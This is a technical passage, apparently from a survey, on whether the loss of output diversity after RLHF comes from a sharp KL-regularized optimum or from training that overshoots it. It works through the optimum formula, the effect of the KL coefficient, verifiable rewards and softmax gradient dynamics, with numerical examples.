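# Sharp rewards or training that overshoots: explaining the loss of diversity in RLHF

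## The two explanations and what separates them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to give the responses people prefer. As a side effect, the model's answers often vary less than before when it is asked the same open question many times. The effect is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites experiments by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made a model's summaries less diverse but did not meaningfully change the diversity of its answers to general instructions.

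Where RLHF does reduce diversity, there are two possible explanations. One is that the quantity RLHF maximizes is highest for a narrow distribution of answers, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. The other is that training overshoots, making the model's distribution narrower than the one that maximizes this quantity.

### How RLHF works

A language model is a *policy* in the sense that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model that enters RLHF is the *reference policy*, and developers have usually already trained it to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback from people, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimizing the policy against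 the reward model.

The feedback usually consists of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The *reward model* is a network, typically another language model with a small extra layer, that gives each response a single score. The standard way to fit it, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

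P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Fitting means choosing the network parameters that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, the *reward gap*, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With a gap of 0, people are equally likely to choose either response. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

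In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with above-average scores more probable and others less probable. The algorithm learns only from responses the policy produces, so a rare answer seldom gets an update, however good it is. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert reports about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

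On its own, this procedure can produce text that is far from sensible, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, where training starts. The *KL coefficient*, β, sets the weight of that penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits how much it can increase its reward.

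### What counts as a loss of diversity

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability the policy gives to response y and ref(y) for the probability the reference policy gives to it. Then

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters because the average is taken over responses from π. If a policy puts all its probability on one response y, the penalty is finite, because the divergence is just −log ref(y), with nothing added for the responses the policy has abandoned. If the reference policy gave y a probability of 0.25, the divergence is 1.39 nats, where a *nat* is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

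*Entropy*, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is zero when one response has all the probability and 2.30 nats for ten equally likely responses. The two quantities are related by

−KL(π ‖ ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ref(y),

so the KL penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for responses the reference policy already found likely. Only the entropy bonus favours variety as such.

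A more concrete measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. It equals Σ π(y)², and its inverse is the number of equally likely responses that would give the same collision probability. Exact matches between long texts are too rare to count, so Skobelev and colleagues instead use the expected similarity of two outputs for computer programs.

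Their survey experiment shows how a model can repeat itself. They asked four instruction-tuned models to answer opinion survey questions as a member of some demographic group. They then divided how often two of a model's answers would match by how often two real respondents from that group agreed. On the World Values Survey, the median ratio for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was 2.92, so it offered roughly a third as many effective choices as the people it was imitating. Another of the four, Qwen3.5-2B, came close to the human level. The experiment compares models with people rather than a model before and after RLHF, so it shows that some models' answers have low diversity but not which stage of training caused it.

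*Collapse* here means that most of the probability is on a few kinds of answer. Some authors use the word more strictly, to mean that some responses have zero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalized problem has a single best policy, which gives every response a nonzero probability, and concludes that KL regularization prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion, so a policy can give every response some probability and still produce the same answer 99 times out of 100.

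### The optimum and the distance to it

The quantity RLHF maximizes, for one prompt, is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ref),

where E is the average over responses from π. To find its maximum, consider moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. Raising π(y) slightly changes J at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y)) − β. At the maximum no such move can pay, so the rate has to be the same for every response. That makes log(π(y)/ref(y)) equal to r(y)/β plus a constant, which gives the *optimum*:

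opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective J is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy and multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(reward gap/β). Large reward gaps or a small β can therefore make the optimal policy sharp. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference policy.

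One more step turns this into something a researcher can measure. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum gives r(y) = β[log opt(y) − log ref(y) + log Z]. Put that in place of r(y) in J, and the terms with ref(y) cancel:

J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ opt)].

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this identity and points out that, within any set of policies, maximizing J is the same as minimizing the divergence from the optimum. The identity can be rearranged as KL(π ‖ opt) = log Z − J(π)/β. Anyone with access to the policy, the reference policy and the reward model can estimate J(π) by sampling responses. Log Z is harder to estimate, because rare responses with very high scores can dominate the sum.

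The distance doesn't show whether training has fallen short of the optimum or overshot it, though. A policy that has barely begun to train and one that has collapsed onto a single answer may both lie a nat away from the optimum. Deciding between the two explanations also requires comparing how spread out the policy and the optimum are.

### Two differences

On the *sharp-optimum* account, most of the loss is the difference in diversity between the reference policy and the optimum. Skobelev and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) for an argument of this kind, that common rewards and penalty settings produce concentrated optima. On the *overshoot* account, most of the loss is the difference in diversity between the optimum and the trained policy.

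Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) give an argument for overshoot in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, although they blame the objective of maximizing expected reward. They show that when two answers are equally good, idealized gradient training increases the ratio of the more frequent one to the less frequent one, as long as the model still gives worse answers. Their derivation has no KL term, and without one every mixture of the two best answers earns the same reward, so maximizing reward doesn't favor a lopsided one. The narrowing comes from the path training takes, so this report's definitions attribute it to training.

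Skobelev and colleagues write the split down in an appendix. Let C stand for collision probability and take some baseline distribution. Then

C(trained) − C(baseline) = [C(trained) − C(opt)] + [C(opt) − C(baseline)].

They average the trained policy's term over repeated training runs. They call the last bracket objective-induced and attribute the other to "estimation, approximation, and optimization". Their baseline is the distribution of human responses, but the algebra works for any baseline, and the reference policy is the natural choice for studying what RLHF does to a model. With that choice, the last bracket is the *objective-induced concentration* and the other is the *excess concentration*. They describe the formula as "an accounting identity, not an empirical result" and measure neither term, so it cannot support either explanation over the other until someone measures them.

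Either term can be negative. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers the reference policy rarely produced, the optimum may be more diverse than the reference policy. If training stops early, the policy may be more diverse than the optimum.

It is tempting to picture training as a walk along a line from the reference policy to the optimum, which the policy either fails to finish or walks past. Distributions do not lie on a line. Dymetman has a toy case that shows the difficulty, with five possible responses, three correct and two wrong, and a *verifiable reward*, meaning that a checker gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The reference policy gives the correct responses 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and each wrong one 0.25. One of his hand-picked policies gives 0.88 to a single correct response, 0.05 to each of the other two and 0.01 to each wrong one. He uses it to make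 a different point about small β, but arithmetic on his numbers with β = 0.2 gives this:

| | Reference policy | Optimum | Hand-picked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Collision probability | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| KL from the reference policy (nats) | 0 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| KL to the optimum (nats) | 1.81 | 0 | 0.64 |

The hand-picked policy earns slightly less reward than the optimum and has less than half its entropy. It has also moved almost twice as far from the reference policy without gaining reward from the extra distance, because concentrating probability on one of three equally good answers adds none. Of the total rise in collision probability, 0.14 is objective-induced and 0.42 is excess. No training run produced this policy, so the example shows only that a policy can lose more diversity than the optimum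 does while earning less reward. Because this is possible, a low reward or a low value of J is no evidence against overshoot.

The optimum depends on the scores of the reward model that the developers actually used, even if those scores are wrong. If they imply much stronger preferences than those of the people whose choices the model was trained on, the resulting narrowness is objective-induced, even though nobody wanted it. Overshoot is different from what Lambert and others call over-optimization, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors, because a policy exactly at the optimum can still be badly over-optimized.

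### Why a policy can miss the optimum

The excess concentration could have more than one source. Training can only reach policies that the model's architecture and parameters can represent, and the optimum may not be among them. Dymetman divides the trained policy's KL divergence from the optimum into two parts, neither of which can be negative. The *policy-class limit*, which he calls the misspecification gap, is the divergence that remains even for the best policy the model family can represent. The *optimization gap* is how much farther the trained policy is from the optimum than that best policy. One gap may reduce diversity while the other increases it.

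One of his examples illustrates the policy-class limit. A response is a string of three tokens, and it is correct when the first and last tokens match. Suppose the model chooses the third token based only on the second. It cannot copy the first token, so it cannot spread its probability over all the correct strings while avoiding the wrong ones. But it can give the same response every time, with one token repeated three times. That response is always correct, and at small β this policy can score better than any diverse policy the model can represent.

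Real language models look at the whole preceding text, so this obstacle is artificial. But Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can match the reference policy restricted to correct answers. He calls collapse at small β a qualitative prediction with no formal guarantee. How much the limit matters for a large model after ordinary RLHF is an empirical question.

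The optimization gap arises even when the model can represent the optimum. Gradient methods can settle in a local optimum or stop too soon, and they work from a finite sample of responses. Dymetman reports that gradient training at small β still collapsed even with a toy model flexible enough to represent the target.

The policy-class limit fits neither account neatly. The sharp-optimum account does not cover it, because the optimum is not narrow. But a better optimizer would not help either, and might more reliably find the narrow policy that scores best within the policy class. Here the limit counts as part of the excess, although "training went wrong" describes it poorly.

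### What depends on the answer

If the optimum is sharp, more careful training reduces diversity further by bringing the policy closer to a narrow target. The remedy is to change the target, either by raising β or by changing the reward so that good answers get more similar scores. If training overshoots, those changes may sacrifice reward unnecessarily, and the remedy is to change the algorithm, such as how it weights rare answers or where it starts. If the policy class is the limit, the remedy would be a more flexible model or a measure of distance that penalizes a policy for leaving out good answers. Dymetman argues for the latter.

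A remedy that restores diversity often doesn't reveal why it was lost. Raising β moves the optimum towards the reference policy but also limits overshooting, so a gain in diversity is consistent with both explanations. The same is true of the correction that Sinha and colleagues propose, which divides each answer's reward by how often the policy gives that answer. It removes the advantage of frequent answers during training, but it also changes the distribution that training converges to, making it proportional to reward. A test that separates the explanations has to keep the reward and β fixed and compare the trained policy with the optimum they define.

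## Theory of the optimum: how reward gaps and the KL coefficient set its sharpness

The reward, the reference policy and β together determine how narrow the optimum is. The formula for the optimum contains Z, a sum over every possible response, which is far too long to compute for a language model. But Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

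opt(A) / opt(B) = [ref(A) / ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Taking logarithms gives

log(opt(A) / opt(B)) = log(ref(A) / ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

At the optimum, the log odds of A over B equal their log odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. Each increase of β in the reward gap multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), so a gap of 4.6β turns even odds into about 99 to 1.

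The rewards and β affect the optimum only through the ratio of reward gaps to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so whether a KL penalty is weak depends on the scale of the rewards.

### The argument that the objective asks for collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base the sharp-optimum account on this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that under common settings, a policy that solved the training problem perfectly would be narrow. In their example, the reference policy assigns two responses equal probability, the reward gap is 0.1, and β is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The gap divided by β is 100, so the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

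If the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer one response 52.5% of the time, so the optimum would turn near-indifference into near-certainty. Much of this effect comes from the choice of β, however. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. The same gap gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.01, but only 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.1.

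GX-Chen and colleagues also count a case with no reward gap as a failure of the objective. If two responses score the same, the last term of the formula is zero and the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. A good response that started out 15 times less likely than another stays 15 times less likely, whatever the value of β. This optimum fails their definition of a multimodal distribution, which requires all high-reward responses to have high probability. But because the ratio doesn't change, equal rewards can explain why RLHF doesn't create variety among good answers, but not why it would remove existing variety.

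The claim changed somewhat between versions. The October 2025 paper states that in very common settings "the globally optimal solution is often by construction unimodal". The 2026 conference abstract instead describes target distributions whose mass "concentrates on a single high-reward region", which is easier to defend because a region can contain many different responses. The proceedings also list the paper under a narrower title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. But the new abstract also makes a stronger claim than the formula supports, that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Any algorithm that reaches a sharp optimum will produce a narrow policy, but one that stops well short of it may not.

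### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. The formula gives these optima:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) | Average reward | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0 |
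| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.477 | 0.350 | 0.173 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.794 | 0.026 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | almost 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At β = 1 the optimum barely differs from the reference policy, because the largest gap, 0.3, is small compared with β. At β = 0.1 the optimum has lost more than two fifths of the entropy. Lowering β further to 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.04 and removes nearly all the remaining entropy. The third answer still has a nonzero probability, but in practice sampling from this policy would never produce it.

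The most likely answer also changes with β. The reference policy makes the first answer more likely than the second by 5 to 3, a log ratio of 0.51, while the second answer's reward is higher by 0.2. These differences cancel when 0.2/β = 0.51, at a β of about 0.39. Above that value the first answer is more likely under the optimum, and below it the second is. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this crossing point for any pair of responses and regard choosing between likely and high-scoring answers as the true role of β. The entropy is still 0.99 nats at the crossing point, so in this example the most likely answer can change without much loss of variety, and the severe loss comes only when β is well below the reward gap.

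The exponential depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the problem with KL(ref ‖ π), the forward KL divergence, in place of KL(π ‖ ref). The optimum is then

opt(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three answers this gives 0.21, 0.73 and 0.06 at β = 0.1, and 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 at β = 0.01. The optimum is less extreme than before but still concentrated. Their conclusion is that reversing the penalty does not by itself guarantee a diverse optimum, although many people expect it to.

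In a language model, what matters is usually the variety of kinds of answer, such as recommending tea or recommending coffee, and each kind has many possible wordings. The formula extends to kinds if exp(r/β) is replaced by its average over the wordings of each kind, weighted by their reference probabilities:

opt(kind A) / opt(kind B) = [ref(kind A) / ref(kind B)] × [average of exp(r/β) in A] / [average of exp(r/β) in B]

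With a small β, the best-scoring wordings dominate these averages. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give A or B, and every wording of A scores 1.0. A tenth of the wordings of B, by reference probability, score 1.5 and the rest score about 0.94, so B also averages 1.0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is about 15 times as likely to give B as A, and 97% of B's probability is on the high-scoring tenth. A researcher who compared only average scores would find no gap and wrongly predict no concentration.

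### How β amplifies preferences

For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the formula can be written in terms of what people prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of people prefer A to B, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the log odds of the preference. Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential gives the odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues prove that opt(y) ∝ ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p here is the share of people who prefer y.

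If the reference policy finds A and B equally likely, these are the odds of A over B at the optimum:

| Share preferring A / B | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 75 / 25 | 1.10 | 3 | 59,049 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 80 / 20 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.05 million | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

At β = 1, the optimum reproduces the split in people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% for the majority's choice.

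The same exponent applies to errors in the reward model. Suppose people prefer A by 60/40 but an overconfident reward model predicts 75/25. At β = 0.1, the error raises the odds of A at the optimum from about 58 to 1 to 59,049 to 1. This barely reduces variety, because A's share rises only from 98.3% to 99.998%. At β = 0.5, the same error raises A's share from 69% to 90%. So when β is very small, even a perfectly calibrated reward model gives a narrow optimum, and overconfidence matters more at moderate values of β.

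A larger β can correct for an overconfident reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons, so β may help as a calibration parameter. In the example, the reward model exaggerates the gap by a factor of 2.7, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.27 brings the odds back to 58 to 1. A single value of β can correct every pair of responses only if the reward model exaggerates all gaps by the same factor.

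Slocum and colleagues infer from this result that even if raters have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimum would produce one of them nearly all of the time. Whether that is right depends on β. A 52/48 preference becomes about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01, but only 2.2 to 1 at β = 0.1. If the preference is exactly even, the optimum keeps the reference ratio at any β.

Amplification can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues train on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. They report that its raters disagree about 37% of the time and that researchers think much of this disagreement is random error. If so, a sharp optimum filters out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does. But if the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion, sharpening suppresses minority preferences.

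### Preference collapse and the role of the KL penalty

Xiao and colleagues make a different argument, which applies even when the reward model is perfect and β is 1. Then the odds of A over B at the optimum are the odds that people prefer A multiplied by the odds of A under the reference policy. The optimum therefore matches people's preferences only if the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. Suppose people prefer A by 60/40, but the reference policy makes B 99 times as likely as A. The odds of A are then 1.5/99, so A gets about 1.5% of the two responses' combined probability. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which the policy virtually disregards what a minority prefers.

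They checked whether reference policies are really so lopsided by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was often so much more likely than the other that its share of their combined probability was close to 1. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They suggest that the policies are lopsided partly because responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length, and two responses of different lengths can have very different probabilities.

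That explanation limits what we can infer about diversity from the measurement. A long answer may be less probable than a short one because it is one of many similar long answers, which together could be just as probable as the short one. A large gap in probability between two exact texts therefore doesn't imply a large gap between the kinds of answer they belong to. Besides, preference collapse at β = 1 is a mismatch with people's preferences, and in the example above the optimum is slightly more diverse than the reference policy, which gave A only 1%. The argument shows that RLHF can fail to repair a narrow reference policy, but it doesn't explain objective-induced concentration, which is the loss of diversity between the reference policy and the optimum.

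A smaller β can make the optimum sharper. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues note that at β = 0.1, any preference above 70% becomes more than 99% at the optimum if the reference policy favors neither response. The 70% threshold is conservative, since by the log-ratio formula a 62% preference is enough.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty's two parts, the entropy bonus and the bonus for responses the reference policy finds likely, because β sets the weight of both. Developers who lower β so that the policy can move away from the reference policy also lower the bonus for variety. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy bonus its own coefficient, α, and leave β to control only the tie to the reference policy. The optimum becomes

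opt(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

With α = β, this is the ordinary optimum. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the three answers in the worked example get probabilities of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. The entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the reference policy's 1.03 and close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. So the optimum does not have to be sharp when the tie to the reference policy is weak.

The drawback is that the reference probabilities are now raised to the power β/α = 0.1, which makes them much more equal. This does no harm with three sensible answers, but a language model can also produce an enormous number of nonsensical texts, and low reference probabilities keep those rare. Xiao and colleagues found that models trained with a pure entropy bonus sometimes failed to write natural sentences, so they restricted the bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy.

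Sinha and colleagues seem to take the opposite view of the KL penalty. They attribute collapse to the maximization of expected reward and write that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". The formula supports their view of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues prove that without any penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, so even a 51/49 preference becomes 100%. Adding the penalty broadens the optimum, and a larger β broadens it further. This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues, who object that a penalty small enough to let the policy learn much is also too small to preserve variety.

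### Verifiable rewards as the contrasting case

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers score the same, and so do all wrong answers. At every β, the optimum therefore keeps the reference policy's probability ratios within each group and changes only how probability is divided between the two groups.

A small β therefore threatens diversity much less with a verifiable reward than with a reward model. If one response has the highest score, the optimum converges on that response as β goes to zero. Dymetman proves that with a verifiable reward, the optimum converges on the reference policy restricted to correct answers. In his toy case with three correct responses out of five, the optimum at β = 0.2 has an entropy of 1.09 nats. Lowering β to zero reduces the entropy only to 1.05 nats, and the correct responses keep their shares of 20%, 44% and 36%.

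Dymetman also derives exact formulas. Let s be the base success rate, the total probability the reference policy gives to correct answers to the prompt. Then

Z = 1 − s + s × exp(1/β)

and the optimum's success rate is

m = s × exp(1/β) / Z

Solving this for β gives the coefficient that leads to a chosen success rate:

1/β = log(m / (1 − m)) + log((1 − s) / s)

The optimum reaches 90% correct answers at a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and at about 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference policy already succeeds 90% of the time, no finite β gives exactly 90%, because any finite β raises the success rate. Dymetman concludes that a target success rate is easier to interpret than β, whose effect depends on how good the reference policy is.

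The last of his formulas gives the optimum's KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL(opt ‖ ref) = m log(m / s) + (1 − m) log((1 − m) / (1 − s))

As β goes to zero and m approaches 1, the KL divergence rises towards −log s without reaching it. The optimum preserves the reference ratios among correct answers, so it can make each one at most 1/s times as likely as before, and it makes wrong answers less likely. The average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, therefore stays below −log s.

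For a base success rate of 10%, this ceiling is 2.3 nats. A trained policy with a higher KL divergence on such a prompt can't be the optimum for any β. Suppose the reference policy divides its 10% evenly among 100 correct answers, and training produces a policy that always gives one of them. Its KL divergence is −log 0.001, or 6.9 nats. The 4.6 nats above the ceiling are exactly log 100, and they come from narrowing 100 correct answers to one. The hand-picked policy in Dymetman's toy case also exceeds the ceiling. Its divergence is 1.22 nats, while the ceiling is 0.69 nats because the reference policy succeeds half the time.

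Using the policy's actual success rate makes the test stricter. Among all policies with success rate m, the optimum has the smallest KL divergence, given by the formula above. If training raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, the optimum with that success rate has a divergence of 0.51 nats. A policy with the same success rate and a divergence of 1 nat has therefore moved farther than the optimum would, even though it is well under the ceiling of 2.3 nats.

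A divergence above these limits proves that the policy isn't the optimum, but not that it is too narrow. A policy that spreads its probability more evenly over rare correct answers is more diverse than the optimum and also has a higher KL divergence. To tell whether a policy is too narrow, a researcher has to check which correct answers gained probability and which lost it.

The limits apply to each prompt separately. Suppose two prompts have base success rates of 99% and 1%. The ceiling computed from their average success rate of 50% is 0.69 nats, but the average of their two ceilings is 2.3 nats. Comparing an average KL divergence with the ceiling for the average success rate could therefore make an optimal policy look as if it had overshot.

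The result also requires the reward to be strictly 0 or 1. If developers add a bonus for good formatting or a penalty for length, correct answers no longer score the same and the exponential effect returns. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 between two correct answers changes their relative odds by a factor of about 22,000.

### What the formula cannot settle

The log-ratio formula is exact, so the mathematics of the sharp-optimum account is sound, but the values assumed for β and the reward gap may be wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues assume a typical β of 0.001, while Slocum and colleagues assume 0.01 to 0.1. The same reward gap can produce a mild preference at a β of 0.01 and near-certainty at 0.001. The size of real reward gaps matters just as much, and it can only be found by measuring actual reward models.

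The formula also cannot show that training reaches the optimum. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) call collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". That is true if the target is narrow and the policy matches it, but a policy could also be narrow because training missed a broad target. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early can reduce the effect of a biased target without removing it, so a policy can also stay more diverse than its optimum.

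The formula makes the testable prediction that when correct answers earn equal rewards, training leaves the ratios of their probabilities unchanged. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model on a task with two equally rewarded answers, nearly every run with the standard objective ended up giving only one of them. The formula predicts that result only if the reference policy already gave that answer almost all the probability.

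## Theory of training: how a policy can become narrower than the optimum

The formula for the optimum can't explain why a trained policy would drop one of two equally rewarded answers that the reference policy gave regularly. The theory of training offers several explanations: frequent answers get larger updates, rare answers recover slowly, finite samples add noise, and the model may be unable to represent the optimum.

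### Frequent answers get larger updates

The simplest model of training gives each answer i its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and sets the answer's probability pᵢ in proportion to exp(zᵢ). This is a *tabular softmax* policy. Gradient ascent in very small steps, or *gradient flow*, then changes the logits continuously. Write aᵢ for the *advantage* of answer i, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. With no KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, so

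d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns from its own responses, so an answer that appears three times as often contributes three times as many updates. Sinha and colleagues build their argument on this equation. If two answers are equally good and better than average, they have the same positive advantage, so the more frequent one pulls further ahead and its updates become larger still.

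Suppose one correct answer starts with a probability of 0.3, another with 0.1, and a wrong answer with 0.6. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Integrating the equations gives this (one unit of time is 1/η updates of step size η):

| Time | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3 |
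| 10 | 0.822 | 0.094 | 0.083 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.964 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 103 |

The second correct answer's probability rises at first, reaching about 12.5% at time 3, because both correct answers take probability from the wrong one. After that, it falls indefinitely.

The ratio does not grow exponentially, however, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues claim. They treat the advantage as roughly constant while the probabilities diverge, but a correct answer's advantage here equals the wrong answer's probability, which falls towards zero as training succeeds. The log ratio initially grows at a rate of (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12. At that rate, the ratio at time 100 would have been about 490,000 instead of 32. In the exact solution, the wrong answer's probability approaches 1/(2t) and the ratio approaches 3.27√t, so eventually the training time must quadruple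 for the ratio to double.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general theorem that leads to the same conclusion. Without regularization, the shortfall from the highest possible reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. The probability of inferior answers therefore can't fall exponentially, because the shortfall would then shrink exponentially too.

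The feedback also depends on the algorithm. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues describes a log ratio that changes in proportion to the difference in reward, but their equation gives a different result. The abstract's rule holds for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates so that the factor pᵢ cancels. Under that rule, two equally good answers keep their ratio. Collapse among equally good answers therefore depends on the optimization algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't. The ordinary gradient produces this collapse, but slowly.

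### What the KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, "as long as the objective remains expected return". A KL penalty changes the objective, however, so this condition excludes the case that matters for RLHF. With the penalty, the reward in the equation becomes the *penalized reward*

gᵢ = rᵢ − β log(pᵢ / refᵢ)

and the advantage becomes gᵢ minus its average over the policy. An answer whose probability has risen above its reference probability now earns less, and one whose probability has fallen earns more.

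Training stops only where pᵢ times the new advantage is zero for every answer. A softmax policy gives every answer a positive probability, so all the penalized rewards must be equal at that point. This condition defines the optimum, so the optimum is the only stationary point among policies that give every answer some probability.

Gradient flow also reaches the optimum. Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with an entropy bonus converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the regularized objective. The KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for answers that are likely under the reference policy. The second bonus can be counted as reward, so the result also applies to the KL penalty. The excess concentration therefore disappears given exact gradients, a logit for every answer, any β above zero and unlimited time.

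The overshoot can be substantial before it disappears. In the example with three answers, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25, so the ratio between them is still 3, and gives the wrong answer almost nothing. In numerical integration, the policy's ratio climbs to about 8.6 at time 27 and falls back to about 4.7 by time 100. At the peak, the collision probability is about 0.75, compared with 0.625 at the optimum. If training stopped at the peak, the policy would be narrower than the optimum, although a longer run would have corrected most of the error.

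The speed of the return depends on β. Once the wrong answer has nearly vanished, the equation for the two correct answers, A and B, reduces to

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = −2β p_A p_B log((p_A / p_B) / 3)

With a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the pull back towards the optimum is ten times weaker at the same probabilities. The ratio peaks later and higher, and takes much longer to recover.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Without a KL penalty, they state, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a penalty whose coefficient β shrinks towards zero but stays positive, training converges to the reference policy restricted to the surviving strategies, with their relative probabilities intact. The apparent contradiction between no penalty and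 an extremely small one arises because the second result assumes that training runs to convergence for each β before β shrinks. A real run has a fixed length, and if it is short compared with the time the penalty needs to act, the run will look as if there were no penalty.

### Slow escape from a narrow policy

Training can still be very slow under the convergence theorem, because the theorem's exponential rate depends on the policy's probabilities and can be tiny when one of them is. Near a *corner*, where one answer has almost all the probability, every other answer's update includes its own small probability p as a factor. The KL penalty raises the penalized reward of such an answer, but only in proportion to log(1/p). The product p log(1/p) still goes to zero as p does, so the correction can weaken as the policy gets farther from a broad optimum.

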